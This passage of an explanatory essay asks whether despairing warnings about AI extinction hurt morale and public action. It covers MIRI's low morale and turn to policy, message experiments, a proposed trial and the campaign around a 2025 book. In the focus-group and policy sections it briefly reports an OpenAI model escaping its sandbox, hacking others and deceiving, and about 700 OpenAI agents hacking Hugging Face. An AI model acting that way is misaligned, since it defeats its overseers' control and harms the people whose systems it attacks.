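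A member of the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion offered advice from a movement that had already faced this problem. Activists there had become too depressed to act, and the group saw this as one of the main threats to its work. It responded with training and events on mental health, which the member said were helping. In the group's experience, people didn't need to be optimistic to find hope that led them to act.

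These comments show that the same text discouraged some people and motivated others. Like activists' stories about Caldicott's speeches, they can't show which reaction was more common. Few of the commenters who said they felt newly determined had acted on it yet.

Believing the world is doomed does not always stop people from making plans. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the writer describes having a daughter who may not live to be a teenager. The writer's wife had written to the child that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to give her a good childhood.

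### Low morale at MIRI and the turn to policy

The best evidence about morale at a single organisation comes from MIRI. In October 2023, it announced that Malo Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive (MIRI, 2023). Soares wrote in the announcement that "in recent years, morale has been low" and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. He added that this had changed somewhat over the previous year or so because growing awareness of AI had opened up new social and political possibilities.

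When a reader asked about the low morale, Bourgon gave several reasons. Most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances. Soares, the chief executive, and Yudkowsky, the founder, had lost hope in the research they had once thought most promising, and they showed their despair openly. Bourgon thought seeing so much of it had been "rough" for the organisation, and hoped to do better at rallying the staff.

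Bourgon had worked with both men for years and had little to gain from criticising them in public, so this is fairly strong testimony that leaders' despair can hurt morale. But Bourgon was describing daily contact with two senior colleagues, and one gloomy post by a stranger may affect a reader much less.

MIRI's new priority was to persuade the public and governments. Its leaders now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree yet, MIRI's leaders wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Yudkowsky had called for such a halt in TIME in March 2023, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

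MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic. They wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan they knew of looked worse. They had also become more worried about the danger, because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected. But their opinion of other people had improved, because policymakers and the public had taken the risk more seriously than the institute expected, after years in which people in the technology industry had mostly dismissed it. In a newsletter that April, MIRI (2024) wrote that it was more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful about agreements to stop.

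When MIRI (2024) posted its new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter predicted that it would have little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, also disagreed with the strategy and argued that the institute could contribute most in the longer term through research.

The new approach continued into 2025. After Yudkowsky and Soares published a book about the danger that year, MIRI (2025) was raising money for further work of a kind it had never tried before.

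### Surveys of people in the field

Surveys cover more researchers but provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's influence. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They generally did not think current work was on track to solve alignment before companies built AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Many were evidently still working in the field despite this expectation, so pessimism doesn't always make researchers leave, though the survey could not include those who had already left.

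The newest mental health figures come from a 2026 survey of around 80 people, which the researcher Spencer Greenberg described in a podcast interview. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common problem, at 68 per cent. About 59 per cent reported burnout, 56 per cent guilt and 54 per cent anxiety. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29 per cent) or fear of death (22 per cent). Just over half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

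*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) notes that the sample was small and self-selected, and included people who worked on animal welfare and other causes. People under strain may have been more likely to answer. The survey has no earlier round to compare with, so it can't show whether morale fell after 2022.

Despair does not seem to be the main problem, because one would expect it to produce more hopelessness and less guilt. People who feel guilty about resting presumably think their work could make a difference. A senior programme manager quoted in the same article suggested that people burn out even without working very long hours, because it is hard to justify stopping when the stakes are so high. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing the interview with Greenberg for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes fear as an alarm that prompts short bursts of drastic action,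 and argues that people cannot live productively in that state for months or years.

The 2026 article's writer had spent that summer at Constellation, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area for people who work on AI safety. One resident had arrived ready to make a major life change for the field but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to explain the burnout. People talked about AI at work, at lunch, at home and at parties, so the resident could never get away from the subject. The writer also noticed poor management, such as unclear expectations and senior colleagues who failed to follow through.

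Problems like these occur in many professions. One reader used an AI system to find comparable figures for early-career academics, and the rates were similar. Between 24 and 27 per cent had symptoms of depression, and 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. Another reader argued that it proved little, because academia is known for bad pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. But much of that money pays for fellowships that last a few months, after which people must reapply, so many newcomers to AI safety have no more security than young academics. It is therefore risky to attribute their stress solely to the prospect of extinction, let alone to what Yudkowsky says about it.

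### Whether failed research came first

The order of events suggests that a lack of progress caused both the low morale at MIRI and Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. Sixteen months before the post was published, Soares admitted that the research push had largely failed. In late 2021 Yudkowsky was already calling the situation "incredibly grim" in public. Soares had been pessimistic since at least 2014, when, according to a newspaper report, he saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Researchers who had spent years on a failed programme would probably have been discouraged even without the post.

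A message that results from bad news can still make morale worse. Bourgon blamed both the lost hope in research and the leaders' open despair. The researcher whose motivation had suffered complained about Yudkowsky's talk rather than a failed experiment. This is a second-hand report about one person, but it describes Yudkowsky's despair affecting someone else who heard it.

Whether a loss of motivation does any harm depends partly on whether the pessimist is right. If a line of research is hopeless, the people who abandon it can do something more useful. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought MIRI's leaders had concluded too much from their own failures. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists also spent decades searching for the ether, which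 does not exist, before Einstein found a better theory. If the commenter was right, widespread hopelessness could discourage the people who might have tried something new.

MIRI's partial recovery tentatively suggests that a high estimate of the risk was not enough by itself to keep morale low. In 2023 its leaders still expected catastrophe and thought that dangerous AI might be closer than before. Yet Soares's outlook improved when he saw a new way to reduce the danger, even though he thought it would probably fail. His statement may describe his own hopes better than the mood of the staff, and the change of chief executive could also have helped. But his account fits the case of the atomic scientists, who lost heart when their plan for international control failed.

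## Experiments on messages about human extinction from AI

When MIRI's leaders turned to the public and governments in 2023, researchers knew very little about how people respond to warnings of extinction from AI. Academics and campaigners have since tested such warnings in surveys and focus groups, mostly in the United States. The messages generally warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some described what governments could do about it. These are alarm messages, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to hearing that it is too late.

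### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear article described only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce those dangers, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

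The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Among those who read the fear article, 9 per cent rated existential risk 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), against 2 per cent of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. People found the fear article less credible than the others, so it might have had a larger effect if they had believed it more.

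Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, so the hope article may have a small advantage or none.

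The hope article's apparent advantage came at least partly from efficacy, the belief that regulation would work. Its readers were more likely to hold this belief, and people who held it supported regulation more. Witte's model predicts this, but Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, so the belief may not have caused the support. Someone who already favours regulation may be quick to say that it would work.

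People who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation, and the fear article increased support even though it described no remedy. This matches the health experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. Roniger's participants also didn't have to think of a remedy themselves, because the survey then offered them one.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Hope reduced support for the pause, perhaps because people reading about progress in making AI safer see less need to stop. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported a similar problem with good news about carbon emissions. Campaigns for a pause and campaigns for a regulator may therefore need different messages.

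Both the fear article and the hope article slightly increased people's stated intentions to find out more about AI risks and to talk about them in the next six months. This suggests that the fear article did not numb its readers, who would probably then have avoided the subject, though people may not act on their stated intentions.

Roniger warned readers to treat the results with caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain the differences.

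### Catastrophe and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Despair could have this effect, because someone who expects everyone to die soon has less reason to worry about a biased hiring system. Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

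Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group's. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

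| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
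| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. The third study's figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, so any distraction there was small. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or".

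The headlines did not bring most people close to despair. In the third study, even those who had read about catastrophe still thought AI was less likely to cause one than to cause present harms. The capability question is also ambiguous, because people rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They could have become more convinced that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

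Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition, which is closer to what campaigners want, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

### Jobs, children and the fear of death

A message can make people take extinction more seriously and still be less likely to make them act than a message about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the strongest and weakest of four messages.

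Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the weakest, and those about extinction came last.

This method ranks messages against one another and cannot show whether any of them works. If all 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not record whether anyone signed a petition or wrote a letter. People may also be poor judges of what would motivate them. In the team's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

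The paper's abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. This matters for recruitment because many newcomers to a research field are about that age. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single low-scoring message can change the ranking. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero.

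All four team members work for organisations that want to influence AI policy or public opinion. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute. They want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they were also arguing that campaigns should begin with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that reduce catastrophic risks too.

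Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", but they acknowledge that no direct experimental evidence shows this happening with AI.

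Their own results fit the theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, even though such weapons could kill the reader and inequality usually doesn't. People in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" also far outnumbered searches for "AI extinction" when the news covered such deaths. If the theory concerns only a person's own death, this interest in strangers' deaths doesn't count against it, but the result for weapons still does.

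The other experiments also count against the idea that people simply reject the message. Articles and headlines about catastrophe raised perceived risk in experiments by Roniger and by Hoes and Gilardi. However, the researchers paid or recruited people to read to the end. People at home can scroll past the same headline, so avoidance may be common in everyday life even if these experiments didn't detect it.

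The low ranking has simpler explanations. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme among those who disagreed, mentioned by 36 per cent, was that other priorities mattered more. They often named climate change, so they were evidently willing to think about a catastrophe. Nothing in the survey suggests that they gave this reason to hide a more uncomfortable one, though people may do that.

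Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The second seems more promising than the fear of death. The team uses it to explain why *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, could reach viewers in 1983, when many people still remembered bombed cities. The film reminds people of death as much as any warning about AI does, so its success, if it had any, is another reason to doubt that the fear of death puts people off warnings about AI.

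### What makes a catastrophe believable

In focus groups in 2026, a real incident persuaded people who had been unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. The script covered current problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then possible catastrophes, and then six government measures, including testing by the Department of Energy, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stricter export controls on AI chips.

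The July script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed test environment), hacked others and used deception. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

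The summary names no sponsor, so readers cannot tell whether a campaign paid for the tests. It also gives no participant numbers or scores, which makes "sizable" impossible to check. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and any of these changes could have helped. The August version acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber with the claim that it was dehumanising them.

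Still, the August script is a good example of an alarm message that pairs a believable threat with a list of remedies. The remaining doubts were mostly about whether the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore regulations or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

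Written stories may also work better than written expert opinion. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk and say how it affected them. Overall, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 81 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88 for increased concern, on a scale from −1 to 3, against 1.52 for a text about worried experts. But the four texts did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and people spent more than twice as long on the story.

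Even the overall increase is doubtful. Wilson had no control group, recruited 20 of the 100 participants from friends and family, and offered three answers for becoming more concerned but only one for becoming less concerned. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how much reading them changed people's concern.

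According to *Paper Summary*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people found that those who became more aware of AI's existential risk after seeing media reports widely endorsed government regulation, though not necessarily military involvement in AI. The study had a similar problem with cause and effect, because the people most easily alarmed may have favoured regulation anyway.

People who know more about AI may be harder to persuade. The median risk estimate of a Harvard audience rose from 50 to 70 per cent in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but short readings did not significantly change experts' beliefs in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One expert compared the argument in a reading to Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which assumed that matching the brain's number of neurons would be enough to match its intelligence.

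Many Americans support strict rules on AI even when extinction isn't mentioned. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents read quotations from five public figures, without the speakers' names, and none of the quotations mentioned extinction. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, while 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. About 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Engagious also found that people supported its six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

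When support is already this high, a despair message might reduce action more than it lowers support in polls. None of these studies recorded whether people wrote to a representative, donated or applied for a job in the field.

### A trial of despair messages

No published experiment appears to have tested how people act after being told that an AI catastrophe is unavoidable. Message testing of any kind is rare in the field. Ben, a communications specialist, looked for organisations that test messages and reports in *Messages, frames and messengers* that the closest example was the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues.

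A useful trial would keep the description of the danger the same and vary what people read about action. Hayes and Clerk did this for COVID-19 by giving two essays the same opening paragraph. For AI, researchers could randomly assign people to six texts of equal length:

| Text | Chance of catastrophe on the present course | What it says about action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not mentioned | Nothing |
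| Alarm | 10 per cent | An international halt would prevent it, and governments could agree to one |
| Conditional warning | Nearly certain | An international halt would prevent it, and governments could agree to one |
| Bare forecast | Nearly certain | Nothing |
| Political despair | Nearly certain | A halt would prevent it, but governments will never agree to one |
| Technical despair | Nearly certain | It is too late for even a halt to prevent it |

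Comparing the alarm text with the conditional warning would show the effect of a higher probability when the remedy stays the same. Comparing the conditional warning with the two despair texts would show the effect of removing the remedy. Responses to the bare forecast would show whether readers think of a remedy themselves, as people who read about tetanus probably do.

Researchers would first have to check that the texts changed the right beliefs. In the climate experiment with a fatalistic ending, participants barely distinguished that ending from a merely pessimistic one. In a trial on AI, researchers should ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, how likely governments are to agree to a halt, and how likely a catastrophe would be if governments did agree. If readers of the technical despair text still think a halt would save them, the trial hasn't tested the effects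 of despair.

Several writers should produce versions of each text, so that one unusually good or bad article does not determine the result. Roniger has also suggested comparing different messengers and ways of explaining the danger, and asking people for their views before and after they read.

The outcomes should include behaviour wherever possible:

- For engagement, participants could choose between reading more about AI risk and switching to another subject. This would be a direct test of avoidance. They could also give part of a bonus to an organisation working on the problem.
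- For policy support, they could rate a halt and some milder measures, then decide whether to send a message to their representative. Researchers would count the messages.
- For entry into the field, a separate sample of students could receive a link to a free introductory course. Researchers would record who enrolled within a week and who finished the first lesson.
- For morale, participants could report hope, anxiety and whether effort seems worthwhile, immediately and a week later.

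To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two texts, the trial would need about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 9,400 across all six groups. Effects on enrolment would be harder to detect because enrolment is rarer. If 2 per cent of students normally enrolled and a despair text halved that share, detecting the fall would take about 2,300 students per group. Researchers could save money by testing only the conditional warning and one despair text on students, but they would still need about 4,600 students.

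The same design could not measure morale among alignment researchers. Only about 125 of them answered the survey by Berg and colleagues, so dividing them among six texts would leave about 21 in each group. Most have also read many predictions of doom, so one more might change very little.

Telling people that they will soon die also raises an ethical problem. Researchers could quote real statements by named public figures instead of inventing a forecast, and exclude people with severe anxiety. At the end they should give everyone the opposing arguments. Waiting a week to do so would show whether an effect outlasts the first shock, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers leave students in despair long enough to see which careers the students chose.

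## The campaign around the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Most of the AI messages in these experiments took only minutes to read. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published a book-length warning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which immediately became a bestseller. A year later two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban the kind of AI it warns about, though much else had happened in AI by then.

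### What the book forecasts

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at everything from science to war, would end up pursuing aims that nobody meant to give it, and that humanity would almost certainly die out as a result. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, their forecast applies if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. MIRI staff had taken the same position a month earlier in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They called extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with today's understanding, but wrote that governments could avert it with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

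The book's warning is conditional, and its authors want governments everywhere to forbid building superhuman AI. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky had expected companies to build it regardless. Some readers still connect the book with that post. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, begins with the post's "death with dignity" announcement.

Soares also makes forecasts that are not conditional on someone building superintelligence. In October 2026 a podcast host asked him whether there was more than a 50 per cent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and he put the chance at "more than 50%", according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. In the same interview he said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

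These statements are compatible. The overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. If the second chance is 95 per cent and the overall chance is 60 per cent, the chance that someone builds it is about 63 per cent. Every 10 percentage points that governments take off that figure would lower the overall chance by 9.5 points.

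The headline of Gioino's article was about Soares's retirement account, which he had stopped contributing to about ten years earlier. Someone who read only the headline would learn that an expert had given up planning for old age, but not that he was still campaigning. David Suzuki's "it's too late" interview had the same problem. Later in Gioino's article, Soares recalls an essay by C. S. Lewis about living under the threat of the atomic bomb, in which Lewis wants people to be playing tennis instead of cowering when the bomb comes. Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for treaties.

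### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Some campaigners who fear superintelligence prefer to talk in public about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists who use chatbots. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons not to:

- People are good at noticing when a speaker's arguments aren't the ones that really move them, and will conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
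- Softening the message is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations about superintelligence go better than people expect.
- Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, lends some support to the point about honesty, though he deeply disagrees that AI may cause extinction. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely believe it may. He is more worried by organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Still, a campaigner who is worried about both jobs and extinction can start with jobs without deceiving anyone.

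The claim that frank conversations go well rests on Soares's own meetings with officials since mid-2023. He describes dinners at which people brought up AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that they worried AI systems might improve themselves and wipe out humanity, and that someone might build such systems within three years. This shows that some politicians already had much graver concerns than the people lobbying them raised. But officials who accept these meetings are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and those who found the subject absurd may have been too polite to say so.

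Soares also thinks that listeners will treat belief in extinction as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Some people who put the risk far lower than Soares does agree with him, since someone who believes the chance is 25 per cent can say so without apology. One critic objected that his stories show which concerns officials accept but reveal little about the effect of tone. A trial could isolate the effect of tone by having one speaker deliver the same warning confidently to some audiences and sheepishly to others.

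The case against opening with extinction rests on evidence about the public rather than officials. Extinction came last in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. Ng cites a large British study in which it "largely failed" to alarm people, while AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage alarmed them more. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and AI's effect on human relationships. A campaign that begins with those concerns might make people more willing to listen to warnings about extinction later.

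Soares replies that such campaigns have not worked. His friends in policy work spent years warning about bioterrorism, and as far as he can tell this led to nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But by then open warnings had not led to any such measure either, so the comparison favours neither approach.

Each side could be right about a different audience. A legislator with an hour can hear the whole argument and ask what to do about it, while a person scrolling through a phone may give it a few seconds. The Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit, told content creators at an event in Berkeley that strangers in bars and airports wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die." Like the legislator, those strangers can ask questions, and Ladish can answer them.

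Online, the messenger seems to matter a great deal. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established YouTube creator to make had 1.6 million. Chasing views can also conflict with the honesty that Soares recommends. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said one of his videos flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper it covered. The video then reached 10 million views.

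### The survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a public talk about the book at Harvard University, and the audience answered the same questions before and after it. Soares wrote up the results with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physics educator who moderated, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

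About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

| Answers from the 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% (range 40–60%) | 70% (range 60–80%) |
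| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median from 50 to 70 per cent overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The rise from 93 to 96 per cent on priority amounts to about two people, although another 11 or so moved to strong agreement.

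Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better weigh the objections, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better. The experts may also have heard Soares's argument before.

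The 96 per cent is almost no evidence of what the public thinks, because people who spend an evening hearing about a book with this title are not typical. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement about priority, and in 2024 only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. AI researchers who answered a similar question about risk in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though their question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded.

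The change during the evening is more informative, because it compares people with themselves. But there was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. About half of those present are also missing from the matched results, and people who disliked the talk may have left without answering.

The survey also can't show whether the talk caused despair. The audience rated the risk on the assumption that nobody would intervene, so a person could answer 95 per cent and still be confident that governments would stop the companies. Nobody asked them how likely governments were to do so, or whether they planned to do anything themselves.

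### From public statements to a bill

Prominent people had warned about extinction from AI well before the book. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that year, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, a former White House official, praised the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Readers can evidently support precautions against extinction without accepting that it is nearly certain.

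Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). However, the wider public seemed to have lost interest. The introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes people who had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

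Interest returned over the next few months. By April, figures as politically different as Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration that included "Keeping Humans In Charge" among its priorities. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

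On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a ban on superintelligence. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 169 million views when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it a few days later in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*.

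Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

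This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for, although one country's law cannot bind people in other countries. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. This extends the ban well beyond hypothetical future machines, an objection the magazine Reason made in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

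Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But some people worried about superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

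The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposed slowing AI down. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations that week. The bill had not become law by early December. Reason reported that Casar now described a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders again urged the Senate to pause and ban the technology, calling AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

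Polls that September found that the public wanted to restrain AI much more than Congress did. Common Dreams reported one poll under the headline *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC at the end of the month, 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

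The questions differed between these polls, so the results do not form a trend. The high figures of 2026 also do not show that the book influenced opinion, since 70 per cent of voters already wanted to make extinction risk a global priority two years before it was published.

### What can be credited to the book

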